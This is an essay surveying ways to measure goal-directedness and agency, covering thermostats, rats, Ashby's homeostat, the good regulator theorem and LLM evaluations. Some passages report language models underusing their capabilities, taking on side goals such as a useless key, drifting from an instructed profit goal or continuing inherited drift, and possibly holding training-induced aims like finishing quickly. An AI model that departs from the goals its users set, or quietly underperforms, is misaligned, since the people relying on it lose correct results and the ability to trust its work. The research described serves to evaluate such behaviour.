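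The thermostat wired backwards also gets the maximum score, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistently doing badly is no more likely to be an accident than consistently doing well. They mention that multiplying the score by the sign of the performance would make such scores negative. That version would be better for control loops, because a loop that amplifies errors does the opposite of one that corrects them.

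If someone unplugs the heater, the thermostat's MEG for the room's temperature drops from 0.69 to zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't score above zero for a utility function it can't affect. This is a sensible property, but it means that the score depends on both the thermostat and its surroundings.

Scores also grow with the number of decisions. A thermostat that makes one clear-cut choice a minute can score 60 × 0.69, or about 41.6 nats, in an hour. The highest score in MacDermott and colleagues' experiments was 37.8. The thermostat's higher score doesn't mean it is more goal-directed, and scores from different tasks are comparable only as fractions of the maximum, if at all.

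### Falling off a cliff

Those experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10, and every other square −1. MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG for this reward, then searched for the utility function that gave the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent the candidates.

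Making the behaviour more random lowered both scores. When 10% of moves were random, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At 50%, the figures were 0.2 and 2.9. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 with only 10% random moves is surprisingly steep, probably because of the kind of mistakes the model assumes. A policy with a high β hardly ever makes a mistake that loses a lot of reward, while a policy with 10% random moves is as likely to move at random next to the cliff as anywhere else.

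In the other experiment, the policy was always optimal and the goal got bigger:

| Goal squares along each edge | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by chance, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well. That column should never be lower than the other column, since the true reward is one of the candidate utility functions. It is lower in the top row because the search can miss the best utility function and so gives only a lower bound.

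The result of searching over utility functions depends on which variables the functions may use. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy can get the maximum score if the functions may depend on its own actions. For example, if a time switch turns a lamp on at six and off at midnight, a utility function that rewards the lamp for being on between those times predicts the switch perfectly. For the same reason, they say, we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Conversely, leaving out the variable that the system pursues can make the score misleadingly low. An observer therefore still has to guess a variable, as in the Test for the Controlled Variable.

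One of their theorems shows that if a system influences a distant variable only through a nearer one, its MEG for the nearer variable is at least as high. For example, a thermostat that affects people's comfort only by changing the room's temperature can't score higher for comfort than for temperature. The two scores can easily be equal, and then MEG doesn't show which variable is the goal.

### Performance against capability

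MEG would give a beginner at chess a lower score than a grandmaster, however much the beginner wanted to win. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate wanting from ability by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used everything it can do:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its capabilities − random result)

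A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues run their tests in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but every reading has a random error of about 10%. In one task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To test how well the model measures, they separately ask it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate 10,000 towers built by someone who makes errors as large as the model's and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

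For example, with four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the best pair 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.35 cm, its score is (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75.

In a second task, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and snippets of Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

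Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. *GDM paper*, a short commentary on an online forum, puts both at over 95% and GPT-4 at over 70%, and calls the measure mostly saturated. Everitt and colleagues emphasise the shortfall from full goal-directedness because the tasks are so easy. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, generated text saying it should probably measure them again, and started building.

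The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly general. This ranking also differed from their ranking by ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower to specification, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. Longer conversations explained only part of the shortfall, because models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time.

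These results depend on the assumption that models use their capabilities more fully on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also underperformed when measuring a single block, the test would underestimate its capability and inflate its score. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given models other aims, such as finishing quickly, and a model that fully pursued one of those would still score low.

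### Can a thermostat hold back?

A thermostat that works in the house exactly as it does on a test bench would score 1. This holds even if its heater is too weak to get the room above 15 °C, because it would still be doing all that it can. It has no other aim and no motivation that could fade. Simple loops therefore get a full score by default, and only more complicated systems can score lower.

However, this depends on what counts as a capability. For example, a room that would be at 0 °C without heating might have a proportional thermostat set to 20 °C and a heater that can add up to 25 degrees. A heater running at a random level would leave the room 8.5 degrees from the setting on average. The room settles 0.4 degrees from the setting if the thermostat's gain is 50, and 10 degrees from it if the gain is 1. If the gain is part of the thermostat's capability, both versions score 1. If the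 capability is only what the sensor and heater would allow, the version with a gain of 50 scores (8.5 − 0.4)/8.5 = 0.95 and the version with a gain of 1 scores (8.5 − 10)/8.5 = −0.18.

We could offer a reward to tell a person who understands heating poorly from one who can't be bothered. This distinction between ability and motivation doesn't apply to a thermostat. For language models, separate tests of each skill give the distinction some meaning, though where the line falls still depends on how the researchers divide up the task.

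### Language model agents in 2026

In the most thorough recent evaluation, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids. A measure like MEG would probably show weaker goal-directedness on the larger grids. But the model might have been just as strongly directed toward the goal and more uncertain about where things were.

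To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the bad moves would have been good ones on that map. They conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

That is probably right, but 58% may overstate it. On an open grid two of the four directions are often equally good, so some mistakes would look optimal by chance even on a badly wrong map. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to treating a blurred map as if it showed one exact position.

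They also found a case in which the model's behaviour served both the goal and something else. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key. A high score for reaching the goal wouldn't show that the key influenced the model's route.

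*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to resisting disturbance. Models managed a simulated portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news pushed them towards cutting emissions. Drift was the share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, it stayed near zero for every model except the old GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers then let other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the experiments. In one version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt stated that the goal covered existing holdings.

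A proportional thermostat would pass this test easily. If someone has let a room cool to 5 °C, the thermostat starts heating because its output depends only on the present reading. Language models can do much that a thermostat can't, but they can be worse than a thermostat at returning to a goal after somebody else has abandoned it.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective and that a score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system.

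In one of their examples, the mouse's grid no longer contains any cheese. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so MEG is zero both for a mouse that searches desperately and for one that wanders about. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available in this case, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues answer this well. They treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that some behaviour provides, and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour in a grid without cheese can't provide any. To learn about the mouse, someone can put it in a grid with cheese, just as an observer could let a mouse out in front of a cat at an empty hole. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach could avoid such cases by taking capability into account. But without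 cheese the best possible result equals the random one, so Everitt and colleagues' formula becomes 0/0.

In another example, there are two mice and one piece of cheese. If the mice compete, each mouse's best move depends on what the other does. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG assumes a causal diagram without cycles, but here each decision seems to depend on the other. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and they require assumptions about what each mouse knows.

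If the two mice choose at the same moment, neither can react to the other's choice, so the diagram needs no circle. If they react to each other's earlier moves, the diagram can avoid a circle by showing those moves in order. An observer can also treat the second mouse's habits as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate MEG in the usual way, but only until the second mouse starts to adapt. After that, the score depends on which responses the observer expects from the second mouse, and the observer can mistake a bluff for an error.

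Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. It resembles Scheffler's problem of the waiting cat, whose behaviour fits several goals. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, but a goal can always be described in finer detail, so the observer has to decide which differences matter. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats defining "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure an AI system as a task for mathematicians.

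Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the scores are relative, but Orseau and colleagues put the word "relative" in their subtitle, and MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables among their limitations. A relative measure can still be reliable. Anyone who uses the same utility function, actions and conditions will get a score of 0.19 for the mouse. Speed is relative too, but physics has a rule for converting it between frames of reference, and there is no such rule for converting a MEG score between choices of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

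### What a high score shows

A high MEG is good evidence that a system's fit to an outcome isn't luck. A thermostat that makes 20 correct choices in a row scores 13.9 nats, which means that a heater controlled by coin tosses would have about one chance in a million of doing the same. People are usually more concerned with whether the system is a simple loop or something that plans, and a high MEG doesn't show which, because both can get the maximum score.

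Orseau and colleagues' method is better suited to that question because it includes simple rules, or "devices", as alternatives. Even so, a result of "agent" means that a goal describes the behaviour more simply than the listed devices do. That will often be true of a large neural network, whether or not it looks ahead. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticises definitions of agency in general on the same grounds, that systems with very different internal processes can perform alike.

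All these scores also describe behaviour under particular conditions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can change when conditions do, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that only happened to fit. Suppose a room gets cold every evening and only then. A time switch that runs the heater in the evening takes the right action every time, so it gets the same 0.69 for comfort as a thermostat, although it doesn't sense the temperature. A cold morning would reveal the difference, because only the thermostat would turn the heater on.

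## Does changing the consequences of actions tell loops from agents?

The thermostat's rule copes with an unexpectedly cold morning, but it is useless if the heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy in response to a change like this in the effects of its actions.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method, which looks only at what a system actually does, could mistake the rock for an agent.

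### A mouse on ice

Their main example has three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle that chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

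*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The best choice changes with the ice and with where the cheese tends to be:

| *p* (goes where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
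| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose, so it should set off away from the cheese.

The mouse's position is a variable, and the rule that links its choice to its position, including the value of *p*, is that variable's mechanism. Picking the mouse up and putting it in the left-hand square changes the variable, while making the ice more slippery changes the mechanism. Kenton and colleagues make the difference precise by supposing that the mouse plays many rounds and can learn only from earlier ones. A change to a mechanism lasts for all the rounds, and the experimenter records what the mouse does once it has finished learning. A change to a variable affects only a single later round, so the mouse has no chance to adapt.

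Most disturbances in the Test for the Controlled Variable, such as a cold night or a push on a cursor, change the value of a variable. A loop can deal with them by following the same rule as before.

### How the algorithms find decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure that doesn't require the observer to know in advance what is choosing or what it is after:

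1. List the variables, and give each one a mechanism. For the mouse, the variables are its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanisms are its policy, the ice and the placing of the cheese.
2. Vary one item while holding all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining one responds. If it does, draw an arrow. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the placing of the cheese.
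3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, do two more experiments. In one, stop the first variable from affecting anything else. If the second mechanism still responds, the first variable matters for its own sake. In the other, stop the second variable from affecting anything. If its mechanism no longer responds, it was changing because of what the variable brings about. An arrow that passes both tests is "terminal".
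4. If a terminal arrow leads to a variable's mechanism, the variable is a decision. If one leads from its mechanism, it is a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Getting the cheese has no further effects in the example, so the first experiment has nothing to cut. If the experimenter then carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, its policy stops responding to where the cheese is, so the arrow from the cheese is terminal. To test the mouse's position, the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. MEG may give a means and an end the same score, so it can't always tell them apart.

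Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must find the best response to every change, and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The proof also assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading to them, which comes close to assuming what the experiment was meant to find out. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions.

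The number of agents depends on how much detail the diagram includes. In actor–critic learning, a common way to train AI systems with rewards, an actor picks actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The full diagram contains two agents, because the actor chooses actions to get high estimates and the critic adjusts its estimates to make them accurate. If actions start to have different effects, only the critic responds directly, and the actor responds to the changed estimates. A coarser diagram that leaves out the estimates contains a single agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.

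### The rewired heater

Kenton and colleagues also apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. Suppose the heater could warm the room by up to 25 °C before the change and can now cool it by as much. On a day when the unheated room would be at 0 °C, the thermostat turns the heater on and keeps it on as the room cools to −25 °C. Its policy doesn't change when the heater's effect does, so under the definition it isn't an agent.

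Some changes to the heater alter what a thermostat does without altering its policy. If a proportional thermostat with a gain of 50 gets a heater half as strong, its effective gain falls to 25 and the room settles at 19.2 °C instead of 19.6 °C. The thermostat's signal to the heater almost doubles, but only because the error does. An observer who saw the stronger signal might think the thermostat had adapted, when it was following the same rule as before.

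Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because its designers would have made it work the other way round if they had known that the rewired heater would cool the room. They treat most AI systems trained by reward in the same way. A policy that is frozen after training won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it isn't an agent, but the training process is one because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

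They have a practical reason for including training. Suppose a website recommends whatever a model predicts its users will click on, and the company trained that model on past clicks. If people's opinions started to respond differently to what they read, the clicks would change, and so would the model and the recommendations. The whole system would then be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, although its objective includes only predicted clicks.

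But including the creation process makes the test classify far too many things as agents. A doorstop would have had a different shape if doors worked differently, so a doorstop together with its manufacturer counts as an agent. So does the rock in the pipe, if a plumber picked it out. The thermostat and the doorstop both fail the test on their own and pass it together with their makers, although only the thermostat corrects errors. Feedback therefore makes no difference to the result, even though it was the whole basis of purpose in the 1943 account.

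For living things, the creation process is evolution. If sweating had warmed our ancestors, natural selection would have removed it, so the sweating loop passes the test if its evolutionary history is included. This is close to Wright's view that sweating has a goal because it exists for its effects. Present-day sweating is less adaptable, because the loop has no other response when the air is too humid for sweat to evaporate, although the person can find a fan.

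### Language models that adapt within a conversation

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before people use it. The model should then not be an agent, according to the reasoning about frozen policies. But Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a model's replies depend on its context as well as its weights. The context is the text in front of the model, which can include a record of its own actions and their results. Starting a new conversation removes what the earlier context carried but doesn't change the weights.

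In an experiment by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B picked up a key in 17% of runs when the key was useless and in every run when it needed the key to open a locked door on the way to the goal. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model's behaviour depended heavily on what the key could do.

The model did not have to discover any of this by trying, because the prompt explained keys and doors and the map showed whether there was a door. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states produced by description from states produced by the consequences of a system's own actions. They cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told to expect them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the people who had received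 or watched the shocks still reacted, but those who had been told about them did not.

A language model also handles a described situation more easily if its training text contained many similar ones. A test closer to the rewired heater would give the model a control labelled "heat" that cools the room, let it read the thermometer, and count the commands it gives before it switches to the opposite command.

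Whether a model that reversed its commands would have changed its policy depends on what counts as an observation. If it is the latest thermometer reading, the policy has changed, because the same reading now leads to the opposite command. But if it is the whole conversation so far, the frozen weights fix a single policy for every possible conversation, and that policy never changes. A rat's policy never changes either, if an observation is everything that has happened to the rat since birth. "Adapts its policy" therefore means something only once the observer has chosen a timescale. Kenton and colleagues choose one when they divide the mouse's life into rounds, and an observer could treat each task in a conversation as a round. On that timescale, a model that reverses its commands is an agent for as long as the conversation lasts.

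*Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, accepts that agency depends on which variables the observer includes. It also treats adaptation as a matter of degree and borrows four levels from Dennett. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. The researchers think language models are probably Gregorian, because people can teach them things in a prompt and they learn much from human writing during training. That reasonably describes what the models can do, but a model that can learn from a prompt may still have some habits that no prompt has changed.

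### What an outcome is worth and what an action does

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with rats, which may press a lever because they want food and expect pressing to produce it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) defines a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the present value of the outcome, and there is a separate test for each.

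Outcome devaluation changes what the outcome is worth. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride after they ate the pellets, which made them ill. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting pellets, those that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the others.

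A later experiment shows how much care the method needs. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence to get water. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and half the reverse. After 15 training sessions, the rats worked for sugar water for one 30-minute session. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, all the rats had 30 minutes with the chain and lever, but nothing they did produced a drink.

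In the session with sugar water, the two groups had worked at nearly the same rate, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times. In the test, the rats with the immediate injection performed the second action significantly less than the others did (*F*(1, 14) = 11.9, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 experiments), but the groups did not differ detectably in the first action. Balleine and colleagues then ran another experiment in which all the rats had the immediate injection. Before the test, half of them tasted the sugar water again and the other half tasted only plain water. Tasting the sugar water again reduced how often the rats performed the first action but made no difference to the second.

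Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes influence the rat's actions. Signals close to the reward directly influence the last action, while the earlier action depends on the drink's value as the rat has experienced it. A rat working for the same drink can therefore pass the test with one action and fail it with another.

Contingency degradation reduces how much an action raises the chance of an outcome, without changing the outcome's value. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment in which Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar and the other for food pellets. The researchers then delivered one of the foods for free, so that it was equally likely to arrive whether or not the rat performed the action for it. For example, if pressing gives a 5% chance of a pellet in the next second, the researchers would also deliver pellets in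 5% of the seconds in which the rat doesn't press. Pressing then leads to a pellet as often as before but no longer makes one more likely. The rats cut back on the action for the free food much more than on the other action.

For the mouse on ice, devaluation would mean changing how much the mouse likes cheese, and degradation would mean changing *p* to 0.5. Responses to the two tests depend on partly different brain tissue. Griffiths and colleagues report that damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, makes rats less sensitive to devaluation but leaves their response to contingency degradation intact.

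A thermostat also gets different results on the two tests. If someone turns the dial down from 20 °C to 15 °C in a room at 18 °C, the heater switches off at once, as if extra warmth had lost its value. The thermostat passes the devaluation test only on a generous reading, since a person changed the reference value by hand. But suppose all the heater's warmth escapes through a window while a neighbour's boiler warms the room at unrelated times. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, although this makes no difference to the room's temperature. It therefore fails contingency degradation, the test closer to Kenton and colleagues' definition.

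### Passing without planning, and failing after practice

A rat can pass the devaluation test without thinking through the consequences of pressing. It could instead use a successor representation, which stores what tends to follow from each situation in the long run and combines that with what each result is worth now. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that the early devaluation studies changed only rewards, so a successor representation can explain their results as well as step-by-step planning can.

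For example, suppose such a system has stored that pressing the lever leads to sugar 90% of the time. If the value of sugar falls from 1 to −1, the value of pressing immediately falls from 0.9 to −0.9. If someone instead disconnects the lever from the sugar, the stored 90% is wrong until new experience corrects it. The system is a planner only in a weak sense, because it compares stored predictions without working out new ones.

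With practice, animals can also lose their sensitivity to changes in an action's consequences. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) presents a simulated agent that reproduces this pattern. The agent has a flexible policy and a simpler default policy, and training gradually copies the rewarded action into the default. If contingency degradation comes early in training, the agent soon responds less. The longer the agent has trained, the more slowly it adjusts. An action may therefore count as goal-directed at one stage of training but not at a later one.

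Whether behavior looks goal-directed can even depend on how the researchers lower the outcome's value. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats learned a task in which the lever's appearance acted as a cue. The eleven rats that worked for grain pellets pressed less when they had just eaten their fill of them, which suggests that their pressing was goal-directed. But the same group looked habitual when the researchers devalued the pellets with illness, and also under contingency degradation.

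### A machine that recovers from reversed wiring

Ross Ashby's homeostat, completed in 1948, is a hard case for any test based on adaptation. Each of its four units has a magnet that turns on a pivot, and sends out a current in proportion to how far the magnet has turned from the centre. The current goes back to the same unit and to the other three, where it pushes their magnets. Depending on the direction and strength of these connections, the magnets either settle at the centre or swing further and further away from it.

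Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions, which set the unit's connections to values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A switch moves only when its unit's magnet is more than about 45 degrees from the centre, and it keeps stepping to the next position until the magnet comes back. Ashby called a system "ultrastable" if it keeps changing its settings in this way until its main variables stay within range.

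Ashby tested the machine by reversing some of its wiring by hand, so that a current that had pushed a magnet back towards the centre now pushed it away. He recorded how the switches responded:

| Arrangement | Reversal | New settings tried, including the one that worked |
|---|---|---|
| One unit connected to itself | First | 1 |
| One unit connected to itself | Second | 4 |
| Two units connected to each other | First | 1 |
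| Two units connected to each other | Second | 3 |

In the two-unit experiment, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. The switch in unit 1 then landed on a setting that reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. The two reversals cancelled, so the pair again corrected its own errors.

Ashby compared the homeostat to an aircraft's autopilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes a small roll bigger and keeps doing so to the end. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll bigger at first, but only until the aircraft tilted far enough to move the homeostat's switches.

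Ashby's foresight can't explain all of this, because he thought of joining two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together, only after he had finished the machine. Joining them made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that made it stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new settings depended on it.

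The homeostat is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' informal definition, because when its currents start to have different effects, its rule for producing them changes until the magnets are back in range. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on ultrastability, says such a system can handle both frequent small pushes to its variables and occasional sudden changes to its parameters. These two kinds of disturbance match the distinction between variables and mechanisms. Di Paolo also notes that the distinction between variables and parameters is ambiguous and depends on the timescale. The same is true for a language model in a conversation.

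Taken literally, though, the algorithms might not classify the homeostat as an agent. One of their experiments stops a decision from affecting anything, and an ideal agent's policy then no longer responds to changes elsewhere. A homeostat unit whose current affected nothing would keep changing its settings as long as something else held its magnet out of range. But a real mouse would probably also keep trying left and right for a while on ice where its choice made no difference, so this would also be a reason not to classify many animals as agents.

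The homeostat doesn't plan. It doesn't predict what a setting will do, and it keeps a setting only because the magnets stay in range. It also doesn't store settings that worked. In the one-unit experiment, the second reversal restored the original wiring. The unit had previously had a setting that worked with this wiring, but it took four steps to find another. Changing the consequences of actions therefore distinguishes adaptive loops from fixed ones, but not from planners.

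### Speed, number of trials and the first attempt

MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and which changes to its surroundings and its utility it can adapt to. To illustrate speed, they compare a person who puts on a coat on a cold day with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. The example usefully contrasts two creation processes, but speed in seconds is weak evidence of planning, because an electronic switch could try thousands of settings while a person was still thinking about one.

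The number of trials in the real world is more informative. A system that tested random settings in a simulation of a room before touching the heater would be a planner, even if its search were as blind as the homeostat's. If a fraction *f* of the settings work, blind search in the world needs about 1/*f* trials on average. In the one-unit experiment, any connection with the right direction works. If half of the settings have that direction, the average is two trials, which is consistent with Ashby's one and four.

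Blind search gets much slower when many things have to be right at once. With ten connections, each equally likely to have the right or wrong direction, a machine that changed them all together would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trials on average. But if a separate loop controlled each connection and stopped changing it once the loop's own variable was in range, all ten would be right after about five rounds on average. A system made of separate loops can therefore adapt quickly without planning.

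Success on the first attempt is better evidence when there are many options. Two of the four reversals in Ashby's records ended with the first new setting, as we would expect if half of the settings worked. If only one setting in 25 worked, a blind search would find it on the first attempt 4% of the time, and twice in a row 1 time in 625. A system with a memory could still succeed on the first attempt by reusing a setting that had worked before, so the change has to be new to the system. The system also needs a way to learn about the change without acting. The devaluation tests provide this by making the rats ill away from the lever, then letting them press it without any reward to learn from.

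Failure on the first attempt doesn't rule out planning, because a planner can have the wrong information. A person who is certain that a heater works may keep turning it up as the room gets colder, and so take longer than a homeostat to turn it the other way.

An experimenter has to change a middle step to separate planning from stored predictions. *Predictive representations* describes a task in which people learn two sequences of states, relearn part of what happens, and then choose between the two starting points. If only the final rewards have changed, stored predictions are enough to choose correctly. But if the middle states now lead somewhere else, the predictions stored at the starting points are out of date, and only someone who combines the old first step with the new second step will choose correctly at the first attempt.

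An experimenter could give a language model the same kind of problem, using controls with meaningless names so that it couldn't rely on familiar text about heaters or keys. If the model chose correctly from many options on its first try after each of many different changes, neither blind search nor a stored list of good actions would plausibly explain its success.

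## Does good control show that a system has a model of the world?

Solving a new problem on the first attempt is good evidence that a system predicted the effects of its actions. Several theorems seem to make tests on new problems unnecessary, because in them success alone implies that the system has a model. The best known is summarized by the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the slogan were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a steady room temperature would be enough to show that a thermostat has a model of the house.

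The answer depends largely on what "model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous even within AI research, and the theorems about control use at least four different definitions.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The slogan "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" is the title of a paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970). They consider a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both. They call the regulator successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied.

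For example, a room might reach these temperatures, in °C, depending on the weather and on what the regulator does:

| Weather | Heater on | Everything off | Air conditioner on | Cellar air blown in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Mild | 30 | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Hot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

Suppose that the three kinds of weather are equally common, and ignore the last column for now. A regulator that heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather always brings the room to 20 °C, so the entropy is zero. If it tossed a coin in cold weather to decide whether to heat, the room would be at 20 °C five times out of six and at 10 °C otherwise, and the entropy would be 0.65 bits.

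The proof generalises this comparison. If a regulator responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by using only the response whose outcome is already more common. The best regulators therefore never vary the outcome for a given state. They might still choose at random between two identical heaters, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". Each remaining regulator has exactly one response to each state.

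The theorem proves only that. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are a mapping of the system's states. They conclude that engineers must build models to regulate well, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

The last column of the table shows how little a regulator has to do to count as this kind of model. A regulator that blows in cellar air whatever the weather also achieves an entropy of zero. It has one response to each state, so it counts as a model of the weather even though it ignores the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this objection and adds that low entropy doesn't mean a good outcome, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350 °F (177 °C) would also achieve low entropy. Conant and Ashby assumed that only one distribution of outcomes has the lowest entropy, which isn't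 true of this table. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version that doesn't need the assumption.

The proof also assumes that the regulator's response can depend directly on the state of the system. A thermostat senses only the room's temperature, so it can't act until the weather has changed it. Conant and Ashby call this method primitive and inferior, and contrast it with a cow's response to a blast of icy air. The cow's blood gets warmer without cooling first, because its skin has sensed the cold.

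They still say that the theorem covers loops that respond to errors, which is true in their sense of "model". Once a proportional thermostat with a gain of 50 has settled, the heater warms the room by 50/51 of the difference between 20 °C and the temperature the room would have without heating. The heater's output is therefore a fixed function of the weather, and an observer could use it as an outdoor thermometer, but the thermostat can't use this relationship to predict anything.

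### When does a regulator have to store a model?

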